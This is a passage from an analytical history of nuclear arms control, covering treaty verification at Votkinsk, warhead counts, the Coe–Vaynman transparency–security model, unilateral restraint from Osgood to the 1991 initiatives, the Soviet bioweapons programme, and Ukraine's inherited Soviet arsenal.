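The INF Treaty was hard to verify at Votkinsk, a Soviet plant that made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that looked much like the banned SS-20. Opening every canister that left the factory would have revealed the SS-25's design, so American inspectors stayed outside the gate and used an X-ray device to measure part of the missile inside a canister. This was enough to tell the two types apart but revealed little else. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The treaty also allowed short-notice visits to listed bases, but inspectors could not choose sites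 outside the list.

By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The treaty allowed them to remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles and to keep the warheads. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied.

START I went further because it limited warheads as well as launchers. Nobody could keep track of every warhead, so the negotiators agreed on counting rules. Each type of missile counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many a particular missile actually carried. A heavy bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry a dozen bombs or more. The limit of 6,000 applied to warheads counted this way, so the real number could be higher.

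The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and bases, notified each other when weapons moved, and shared most of the data that missiles transmitted during test flights. Inspectors could compare the lists with what they found. To check how many warheads a missile carried, they chose a missile at a base, and its crew opened the front end with the warheads under a cover. They could count the warheads through the cover without seeing their design.

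New START kept this method but counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile. Each bomber still counted as one warhead. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The pandemic interrupted inspections in 2020 and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Its last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, on 540 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

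### How many weapons are left

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a fall of 83 per cent. These are estimates from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated). Most governments keep the real figures secret.

The total includes warheads that armed forces have retired but not yet taken apart. Missile and aircraft units no longer have these warheads available for use.

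| Country | Usable | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 0 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | 510 | 0 | 510 |
| **World** | **9,745** | **2,442** | **12,187** |

About 4,000 of the usable warheads were on missiles or at bomber bases, and the rest were in storage.

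The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number of usable warheads grew by about 130 during 2025, though part of the increase reflects better information about Russia rather than new weapons. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), this was the ninth annual rise in a row.

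It is hard to say how much of the long decline was due to treaties. Officials often credit them, but Kristensen and colleagues point out that the overwhelming part of the reduction took place in the 1990s. The Cold War had just ended, and both countries were also making cuts that no treaty required. The treaties in the table limited missiles, bombers and the warheads on them. None required either side to dismantle warheads, so a government could meet its limits by moving them into storage.

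### Seeing enough, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman think that the expectation of cheating can't fully explain why arms agreements are rare, though most people would probably give that explanation. A state that keeps its promise can prove it by letting the other side look. If inspectors could go anywhere without notice, they would discover cheating immediately, and neither side would need to trust the other. We therefore also need to explain why states refuse such inspections.

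Coe and Vaynman argue that arms agreements are rare because inspectors see too much. A visit to confirm that a base has no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base, or how poorly equipped its troops are. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it learns than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

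In their model, state B might arm and state A watches it. An attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds within the year with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ and ends the deal. S is the value the two states save by having a deal instead of an arms race or a war. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than after being caught. As before, δ is the discount factor. Without inspections, a deal is possible only if

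δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right-hand side is what B can expect to gain by cheating for a year. The left-hand side is the largest reward that A could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that B would lose it by cheating.

Suppose the states divide something worth 100 a year and δ is 0.9, which makes the whole future worth 1,000. A war now would leave A with 580 and B with 400, so a deal saves them 20 in total. B gives up 1 to attempt to arm, and the attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. New weapons would raise B's prospects from 400 to 460. Cheating is then worth 4.4 to B, and a deal is possible if A would detect at least 16 per cent of failed attempts, which satellites and spies might manage. If the weapons were more decisive and raised B's prospects to 560, A would have to detect 72 per cent.

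If satellites and spies are not good enough, B has to let inspectors in, but what they learn must not make attacking too attractive to A. B could expel the inspectors and start arming, which would be worth about 405 to B in the first version of the example. A deal must give B at least that much, which leaves at most 595 for A. Without inspections, A could get 580 by attacking. If what the inspectors learn raises the value of attacking by more than 15, A will prefer to attack, and B will foresee this and keep the inspectors out. With the more decisive weapons, an increase of only about 5 is enough.

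If inspections revealed nothing except whether B was arming, the two states could always reach a deal, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. The model also implies that some limits are easier to agree on than others. Warships, for example, are easier to limit than cyber weapons because they are large and look different from civilian ships. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less intrusive monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden bombs matter much less to a rival that still has a hundred.

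### How well the evidence fits

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, and the years between the world wars fit it best. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in yards where spies could easily watch them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors had managed to monitor Germany's forces after 1918, so monitoring was possible. But Britain did not want inspectors in its depots. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know.

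Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, so many American officials concluded that he still had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that he was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that ran his bodyguard. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy American officials would also have made it easier to remove him. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

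The third period is the Cold War, where SALT I and the INF Treaty match the model's predictions. The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This share shows how important the cases are, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

The INF case is less conclusive than it looks. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the Soviet leadership decided in the mid-1980s that inspections were fairly harmless, and that its generals opposed them mainly to hide waste and incompetence. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted better relations with the West, so wanting a treaty may have made him readier to think inspections harmless, rather than the other way round. Internal Soviet records are also harder to obtain than American ones.

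The theory explains why states sign agreements better than why they leave them. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted to build missile defences, and did not claim that Russia was cheating. American intelligence detected what Washington considered a Russian violation of the INF Treaty, but detection neither deterred Russia nor persuaded it to change course. Russia suspended New START during its war in Ukraine, although the inspection methods had worked for years.

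Other scholars start from politics. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world affairs. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) accepts that verification matters but first asks why adversaries negotiate at all. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because the United States wants stability and its rivals want to overturn the existing order. This seems too sweeping. The Soviet Union was dissatisfied with the existing order, yet it destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did under the INF Treaty.

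The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes a narrower complaint that is harder to dismiss. It argues that the US government tends to be slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If so, better monitoring will do little good, because a country that expects no punishment has little reason to fear being caught.

### Unequal arsenals, ratification and new weapons

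Countries agree on equal limits most easily when their arsenals are already about equal. China has 620 warheads, while the United States has about 3,700 usable ones. A treaty that froze both arsenals would leave China permanently with the smaller arsenal, and one that set the same ceiling for both would require either deep American cuts or permission for China to build thousands more. According to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has less motivation to accept limits because of this disparity.

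A third country makes agreement harder, even if all three are allowed equal arsenals. If the United States, Russia and China could each deploy 1,500 warheads, each would face a combined 3,000 from the other two. American planners worry about deterring Russia and China at the same time, and Russian planners must also consider British and French weapons. A treaty between two countries avoids this problem but doesn't limit a rival outside it. American officials complained that the INF Treaty banned the United States from having missiles that China, which had never signed it, was building in large numbers.

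Governments also have to get agreements approved at home. An American treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one. President Carter signed SALT II in 1979, but asked the Senate to put off its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the treaty never came into force. START II, signed in 1993, never did either. The Russian parliament attached conditions about missile defence, and Russia abandoned the treaty when the United States left the ABM Treaty. Coe and Vaynman suspect that domestic opposition is partly a symptom of their trade-off, because hawks would have a weaker case against a treaty if thorough monitoring were safe. This explains opposition based on fear of cheating better than it explains the failure of SALT II, which Carter shelved because of the invasion.

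New technology can get around a limit that looked sufficient when states agreed to it, as putting several warheads on each missile did with SALT I. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that New START did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons or some of the new types that President Putin had announced. One of these is Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia tested in October 2025, claiming it flew 14,000 km. Technology can also help states verify compliance, as satellites did in 1972 and the X-ray device did in 1987.

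### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, five years after Washington and Moscow used the only extension it allowed. No treaty has limited American and Russian nuclear forces since. Moscow had proposed that both sides keep to the main limits after the treaty ended, but Washington wanted a better deal that included China. Russia said it would stay within the limits for the time being. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

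The six months passed without a new agreement. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'Better' Became the Enemy of the Good", 2026), there was no dialogue in August and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 11 November Russia and its military allies said they regretted that nobody had taken up the offer to preserve the limits (Sputnik International, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026).

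Eight days later, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, the first meeting of its kind. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated the 1985 declaration by Reagan and Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the leaders set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks.

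The old dispute over who should cut first has also returned. Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, the Chinese asked whether he would cut the American arsenal by 2,000 weapons. He said a country needs only about ten weapons, but that such cuts would be hard for him. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep reductions. Xi did not repeat this condition before the summit, which may or may not be a small opening for talks.

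China is meanwhile expanding its arsenal quickly. Kristensen and Korda estimate that its stockpile grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025, and that it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The Pentagon has said that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields and will have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. But most Chinese warheads are still in storage, and Kristensen and Korda expect China's stockpile to remain much smaller than Russia's or the United States'.

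Russia and the United States could expand their deployed arsenals faster than China without building new missiles, since both have stored warheads and room for them on existing missiles. The Washington Times (2026) adds that the United States could also reactivate empty launchers. Satellites can't easily see a crew adding warheads inside a silo, and no inspectors now visit to count them. Each government therefore has to guess how many warheads the other has added, and a cautious one will probably guess high.

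### What the successful agreements had in common

The agreements that took effect limited things that were large, slow to build and easy to count. When satellites were not enough to check compliance, negotiators found ways for inspectors to verify one fact without learning much else, for example by counting warheads while they were covered. Negotiators settled for an acceptable chance of catching a serious violation because nobody could guarantee catching every small one.

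The parties were also roughly equal overall, even when their forces differed. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers, but American advantages elsewhere made up for them. Each government could therefore tell its generals and legislature that it was not accepting inferiority.

Most importantly, each side kept enough weapons to retaliate. If two countries have 6,000 warheads each, a country that hides another hundred gains almost nothing, and the other has time to respond. Even the INF Treaty, which abolished a class of missile, left thousands of longer-range warheads that could hit the same targets. Under the Baruch Plan, by contrast, both countries would have ended up with none, and a government that hid a few bombs would have been the only one with any.

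## What happens to states that hold back alone?

A government that cannot get an agreement can still limit its own weapons and hope that its rival follows. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried this during the Cold War. They risked fairly little, because each kept thousands of nuclear warheads. South Africa, Kazakhstan and Belarus went further and gave up all their nuclear weapons, and Libya gave up its programme to build them.

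### Osgood's arms race in reverse

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, thought a state could start a cycle of mutual restraint by holding back first. He called this method graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT, and set it out in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. In October 1961 he had told a Harvard disarmament group that the arms race itself gave some reason for hope, according to the student newspaper's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He argued that the great powers had built systems to respond to each other's moves, so they might respond to a step down as they did to a step up.

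A state using the method announces a small step and a date, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites its rival to do something of the rival's choosing in return. The state then takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has agreed, and in a form the rival can check. If the rival reciprocates, the state takes a bigger step next. If the rival does nothing, the state keeps taking small steps for a while. If the rival tries to take advantage, the state pushes back just hard enough to restore its position and then renews the offer. The state spreads its steps over different areas so that no single capability is weakened too much, and it never gives up its ability to retaliate.

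With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma, holding back alone for a year can be worth trying. Two states that both arm get 1 a year each. If one holds back for a year and its rival doesn't, it gets 0 that year, which is 1 less than if it had armed. If the rival joins it from the next year on, both get 3, a gain of 2 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9 that gain is worth 18, so a one-year attempt is worthwhile if the chance that the rival joins is better than one in eighteen.

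This assumes that failure brings a loss of only 1. If the rival could use the year to seize a province, and the loss were 100, the chance of success would have to be about 85 per cent for restraint to be worthwhile. Osgood insists on small steps and on keeping the means to retaliate to limit the loss if restraint fails.

### Pauses in nuclear testing

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, having just finished a series of tests. The United States and Britain finished their own tests that autumn and also stopped. After two final Soviet tests in early November, none of the three tested for almost three years, although they had signed no agreement. President Eisenhower had proposed technical talks on how to monitor a ban, and according to a Hoover Institution history, scientists from both sides agreed on a system. Their governments, however, could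 not agree on the inspections.

Khrushchev ended the testing pause at the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. The Soviet Union carried out more than fifty tests by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, which it must have been preparing during the pause. The United States resumed testing underground within about two weeks but needed until the following April to start a large series in the atmosphere. It had lost some months, but it was well ahead in long-range weapons and just as able to retaliate as before.

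American officials remembered the episode as a Soviet trick, although Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing and had promised to give notice first.

President Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. He said in a speech that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, he was familiar with Osgood's book. Within ten days the American and Soviet governments had agreed to set up a hotline, and within a month and a half they had completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Russia Matters, a website on US–Russian relations, reports that both then announced modest troop withdrawals in Central Europe and cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons,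 without having negotiated any of these steps in detail.

This is probably the best case for Osgood's method, but the missile crisis had frightened both governments, and they might have reached a test ban without the speech. The momentum was fading by autumn, partly because West Germany and other allies were uneasy. The treaty left underground testing legal, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The Soviet Union had about 200 intercontinental missiles in 1964 and more than 1,000 by the end of the decade.

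Mikhail Gorbachev's pause got much less in return. He stopped Soviet tests on 6 August 1985 and promised to continue the halt beyond the end of the year if the United States joined. It did not, but he still extended the halt several times. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) explains why President Reagan refused. The United States wanted to test a new generation of missiles and missile defences that it was developing, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. Reagan's officials wanted verification, and many of them remembered how the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961. They also believed that Moscow had run unusually many tests just before stopping. Gorbachev made the offer public a day after sending it privately, which made it look to them like propaganda.

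A step like this is weaker evidence of sincerity if an insincere leader would probably have taken it too. Suppose Washington thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Gorbachev sincerely wanted restraint. If a sincere leader would have stopped testing 80 per cent of the time and an insincere one 20 per cent, the halt should have raised Washington's confidence in his sincerity to 80 per cent. But a leader who had just finished his tests had little to lose by stopping. If an insincere one would have stopped 60 per cent of the time, Washington's confidence should have risen only to 57 per cent, below the two thirds that a state in the stag hunt needed before it would hold back.

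After an American test in April 1986, the Soviet government declared that it no longer felt bound by its moratorium on nuclear testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. But Gorbachev did not resume testing, and in August he extended the moratorium to the end of the year. That December, seven senior officials, including the foreign minister and the head of the KGB, sent the party leadership a secret *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986). They counted 23 American tests during the moratorium and warned that abstaining any longer might harm Soviet security.

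They also wanted to keep the good publicity. They suggested waiting for the first American test of 1987, testing no more often than before the pause, and announcing the decision late in the week, when the Western media covered world events most fully. So Reagan was partly right about the propaganda, but the officials' worry about security suggests that the restraint was also real.

The United States tested in February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing later that month. By then, experts from both countries were meeting regularly to discuss testing. In 1988 they measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 their governments ratified two testing treaties signed in the 1970s. Bidgood and Revill credit Gorbachev with helping to revive the subject. It is hard to say how much he helped, since Reagan had been proposing visits to test sites since 1984.

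### The withdrawals of 1991

President Bush's announcement of 27 September 1991, and Gorbachev's reply eight days later, led to much deeper cuts. Their promises, and a further round in January 1992, became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The table lists the main promises of 1991.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and mines |
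| Ships and attack submarines | Remove tactical nuclear weapons and destroy many | Remove tactical nuclear weapons and destroy some |
| Air defence | – | Withdraw nuclear warheads and destroy some |
| Long-range forces | Take bombers, and missiles due to go under START I, off alert | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missile programmes and a short-range missile for bombers | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |

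Bush meant to go ahead even if Gorbachev did nothing. In August, Communist hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and for a few days nobody in Washington was sure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Bush wanted the smaller, widely scattered weapons moved quickly into secure storage. He also wanted to save money. A treaty would have taken years, and as Sokov and Potter (2018) point out, governments could take these steps without asking their legislatures.

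The United States and the Soviet Union were mostly giving up weapons they no longer wanted. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from surface ships, and NATO had called in July 1990 for an agreement to eliminate nuclear artillery in Europe. Some Soviet officials doubted that Bush was serious, but the country was running out of money, and an internal estimate put the savings at 11 billion roubles. Gorbachev's advisers also considered scrapping all the long-range bombers, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

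The American initiative was also partly a late reply to Gorbachev. The National Security Archive (2016) found that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, writes that the American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, its biggest reduction in so short a time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* reports that it fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years and attributes most of the reduction to the initiatives. According to NTI, the two countries together may have withdrawn about 17,000 tactical weapons.

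Nobody could check whether the United States and the Soviet Union made the cuts to tactical nuclear weapons that they had promised. A nuclear artillery shell is small enough to hide from satellites in an ordinary bunker. In October 1991 the two countries' presidents approved talks on ways of tracking the cuts, as the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders Approve Ways to Verify Arms Cutbacks* reported, but no system of inspections followed. The promises were not legally binding, so either side could drop them. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that the United States had promised to keep tactical weapons off its ships only in "normal circumstances", which implied that they could return in a crisis.

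American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete its cuts to tactical nuclear weapons. By the mid-2020s, Russia had well over a thousand tactical warheads by most outside estimates, while the United States had about 200. The imbalance matters much less because the United States also has thousands of strategic warheads.

### The biological weapons that Moscow kept

The worst response to American restraint involved biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and ordered plans for disposing of the American stockpile. His generals did not greatly value these weapons, and his science advisers had concluded that they acted slowly, stored poorly and were too unpredictable to be much use on the battlefield. The United States had nuclear weapons for retaliation, and it kept its chemical weapons too. Nixon was also under pressure over the use of tear gas and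 herbicides in Vietnam.

The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Britain had proposed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971, according to Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. In April 1972, both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which contained no system of inspection.

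By then the Soviet leadership had decided to expand its own programme, a decision that Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates to some time between 1969 and 1971. After signing the ban, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. It produced Marburg virus as a weapon and used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier or harder to treat. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, many of them behind a civilian front. Western governments learned the programme's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but Russian officials under President Putin have denied it.

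American restraint may partly explain why Moscow cheated, because a secret weapon is more valuable when nobody else has it or is prepared for it. But Zilinskas finds other motives too. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, saw weapons as the way to get money for it. He reportedly said that the party leadership would pay nothing for ten medicines but would give full support to one weapon. The generals habitually copied American technology, and they worried about war with China as well as with the United States.

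The KGB also told scientists in the programme that the Americans were still secretly developing biological weapons. Its directors probably knew this was false, but many of the scientists and some military planners may have believed it. When the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons laboratory in 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. If the Americans really had continued their programme, that would only have helped those who wanted a Soviet one.

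Not knowing what Moscow was doing hurt the United States, which could otherwise have put more effort into vaccines and treatments. It is less clear that destroying its own biological weapons hurt the country, since it could still answer an attack with nuclear ones. A country with no other deterrent would have had more to fear from the deception.

### Four states that gave up everything

South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs, joined the NPT in 1991, and told the world about the bombs two years later. It asked for no security promise in return, as the Soviet-backed threat was fading and white rule was ending. The country escaped its isolation and most sanctions, mainly because apartheid was ending. No neighbour was strong enough to attack it, and none has. It kept the highly enriched uranium from the bombs under international safeguards, so its decision was not completely irreversible.

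Kazakhstan inherited SS-18 missiles as well as bombers and their cruise missiles, but the launch codes were in Moscow. The Soviet Union had carried out 456 nuclear tests in eastern Kazakhstan, where many people blamed radiation for their illnesses, and a popular movement had forced the test site to close in 1991. The government also wanted foreign investment in its oil and good relations with both Moscow and Washington. It received security assurances, American money for dismantling, and payment for about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium that an American team flew out in 1994.

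Nobody has attacked Kazakhstan since it gave up its nuclear weapons, although it has a very long border with Russia and received the same assurances from Moscow as Ukraine did. The assurances are unlikely to be the reason. Kazakhstan has stayed in a Russian-led military alliance, and its government invited Russian troops in during riots in January 2022, who left within a couple of weeks. Moscow has had less reason to use force against a friendly government than against one that was turning to the West.

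Belarus, which also had tactical weapons, did not control its missiles either. Fallout from the Chernobyl accident had contaminated about a fifth of its territory, and in its 1990 declaration of sovereignty it set the goal of becoming neutral and free of nuclear weapons. It received assurances and American disarmament aid, but Washington cut off most of the aid in 1997 over the government's human rights record. Belarus has not been invaded, but it did not become neutral. It let Russian troops use its territory to invade Ukraine in 2022, dropped the non-nuclear pledge from its constitution days later, and since 2023 has said that it is hosting Russian nuclear weapons.

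In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's chemical weapons and its nuclear programme, which had never produced a bomb. The programme consisted of centrifuge parts, some uranium and a bomb design bought on the black market. Gaddafi wanted an end to sanctions, and the invasion of Iraq that year may have frightened him, though he had been talking to Washington and London in secret since 1999. After the deal, most sanctions ended and the United States restored diplomatic relations. In 2011 the United States, Britain, France and other NATO countries bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October.

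| State | Gave up | Received | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six bombs of its own | No security promise | No attack |
| Kazakhstan | Over 1,000 Soviet warheads | Assurances, money | No attack, alliance with Russia |
| Belarus | 81 Soviet missile warheads, tactical weapons | Assurances, some money | No attack, dependence on Russia |
| Libya | Unfinished nuclear programme, chemical weapons | End of most sanctions | NATO bombing, fall of the government |

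In March 2011, a North Korean foreign ministry official said that Libya was teaching the world "a grave lesson" and called disarmament agreements "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", as quoted in The Intercept's *Lesson From Ukraine*. North Korea had already tested two nuclear devices by then, so Libya cannot explain why it wanted nuclear weapons. The statement may have been an excuse for a decision made long before. Still, Libya gave North Korea a good reason to distrust any similar offer, and North Korea reacted furiously in 2018 when an American official proposed Libya as a model.

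Keeping the programme probably would not have saved Gaddafi. It was years from producing a weapon, and the United States or Israel might have bombed it first, as Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. A finished bomb might have kept NATO's aircraft away, but it would not have stopped Libyans from rebelling.

### What makes restraint cheap or costly

When a rival did not match a superpower's restraint, the superpower was still protected by the weapons it had kept. Reagan continued nuclear testing throughout Gorbachev's pause, but this did not make the Soviet Union noticeably easier to attack. Libya had no comparable reserve, so when Western governments changed their minds about Gaddafi, he could only protest.

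Whether a state has a hostile neighbour matters about as much. South Africa had no nuclear deterrent after 1991 and did not need one. Kazakhstan and Belarus bordered Russia, a much stronger country, but stayed on good terms with it, which limited their choice of other partners. An ally can replace a deterrent, at least if it is willing to fight. South Korea gave up a secret weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure, but it kept its alliance with the United States and the American troops stationed there.

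Reversibility makes restraint safer but less convincing. Gorbachev could resume testing within weeks, so stopping was a modest risk, and Washington treated it as a modest gesture. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want a response to choose steps that require sacrifice and are difficult to reverse. That is sensible advice for a country with thousands of warheads, which can destroy a few hundred to prove that it is serious, but it could be reckless for a country with six. Any step small enough for that country to survive if its rival doesn't respond would be too small to persuade anyone.

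Timing affects how a rival responds. Bidgood and Revill find that the 1991 steps succeeded when both superpowers had finished modernising their forces and were already cooperating, whereas Gorbachev's 1985 pause met an American build-up and considerable suspicion. This is a little discouraging, since restraint seems to get the best response when rivals need it least. Their finding rests on only three cases, all American or Soviet, and they warn against generalising.

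The states that disarmed completely are an even poorer sample. The Intercept argues that nations which give up a nuclear deterrent for promises are often "signing their own death warrants". Its examples are Ukraine, Libya and Iran, but Libya and Iran had no nuclear weapons to give up. It leaves out South Africa, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which gave up theirs without similar consequences.

Counting every case would not show whether disarming makes a state less safe, because states that felt safe were more likely to disarm. Suppose ten states have nuclear weapons, and five of them have a neighbour that will attack whether or not they are armed. Four of the five safe states disarm, but only one of the five threatened states does. One in five of the disarmed states is then attacked, compared with four in five of the armed ones. Disarming seems to protect states, even though the weapons made no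 difference in this example. A fair comparison would need threatened states that disarmed and equally threatened states that did not, and there have been very few such cases.

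## Why did Ukraine give up the weapons on its soil?

Ukraine comes close to being the missing example of a state that disarmed despite fearing a rival. It gave up every nuclear weapon on its territory, although some of its politicians already feared Russia. The decision took a long time, and parliament spent much of 1992 and 1993 adding conditions to the pledge it had made in 1990.

### What the Soviet Union left behind

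The Soviet armed forces had 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 long-range bombers in Ukraine. The missiles were in silos around Khmelnytskyi in the west and Pervomaisk in the centre. The table combines counts from Budjeryn's history of the post-Soviet cases and *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017), a study of how Ukraine's leaders thought about the weapons.

| Weapons | Number | Nuclear warheads |
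|---|---|---|
| SS-19 missiles | 130 | 780, six on each |
| SS-24 missiles | 46 | 460, ten on each |
| Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers | 44 | About 600 to more than 1,000, on cruise missiles |
| Tactical weapons | – | About 2,600 to 2,900 |

Nobody has established exactly how many cruise missiles there were, but the usual figure of about 1,900 strategic warheads implies roughly 660 cruise missiles. *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of more than 4,500 warheads, including tactical ones. It contains three reviews of Budjeryn's book *Inheriting the Bomb* and her reply, and is a good guide to what specialists still dispute.

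Ukraine also had much of the industry behind the missiles. According to Sinovets, Ukrainian factories had produced 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles, and the Pivdenmash plant in Dnipropetrovsk (now Dnipro) built the SS-24. The country had uranium mines, fifteen power reactors and close to 300 kg of highly enriched uranium. But it had no plant for enriching uranium, extracting plutonium from spent fuel or building warheads.

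### Who controlled what

Only Moscow could launch the strategic missiles. On 25 December 1991 Gorbachev handed Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike, as Budjeryn recounts in *Denuclearization Again*. Under agreements made that month, Yeltsin was supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over a special telephone line before using nuclear weapons. But within weeks, Kazakhstan's president told a French minister that Yeltsin had secretly decreed that he could skip the consultation in an emergency.

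Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, took what he called administrative control of the weapons in April 1992. His defence ministry set up a centre to oversee everything about the missile and bomber units except the system for ordering a launch.

Kravchuk also wanted a technical way to block a launch, since any retaliation would fall on Ukraine. The head of a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance told him that nobody could build one into the system without Russian agreement. He settled for a spoken code shared with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk was not to carry out an order from Moscow unless Kravchuk gave him the code.

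Pifer and colleagues discuss how much power this gave Kravchuk. Pifer remembers Ukrainian officials assuring American diplomats that no missile would be launched without their president's order. Budjeryn replies that this is the arrangement she described, a procedure that depended entirely on Mikhtyuk's loyalty. The two accounts are compatible, and the procedure never had to be tested.

Budjeryn, citing a memoir by a general who commanded one of the missile divisions, now concedes that her book was wrong to say that Moscow still ran the central stores of spare warheads. Ukrainian officials told the Americans in 1993 that Ukrainian personnel ran them, and retired Russian officers later confirmed this to Pifer. It remains unclear when the senior missile commanders swore loyalty to Ukraine. Pifer heard that everyone had done so in 1992, while Budjeryn dates their oath to February 1994, and he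 says he cannot explain the difference.

So Ukraine had physical custody of the warheads without operational control. It could refuse to hand them over, but it could not fire them.

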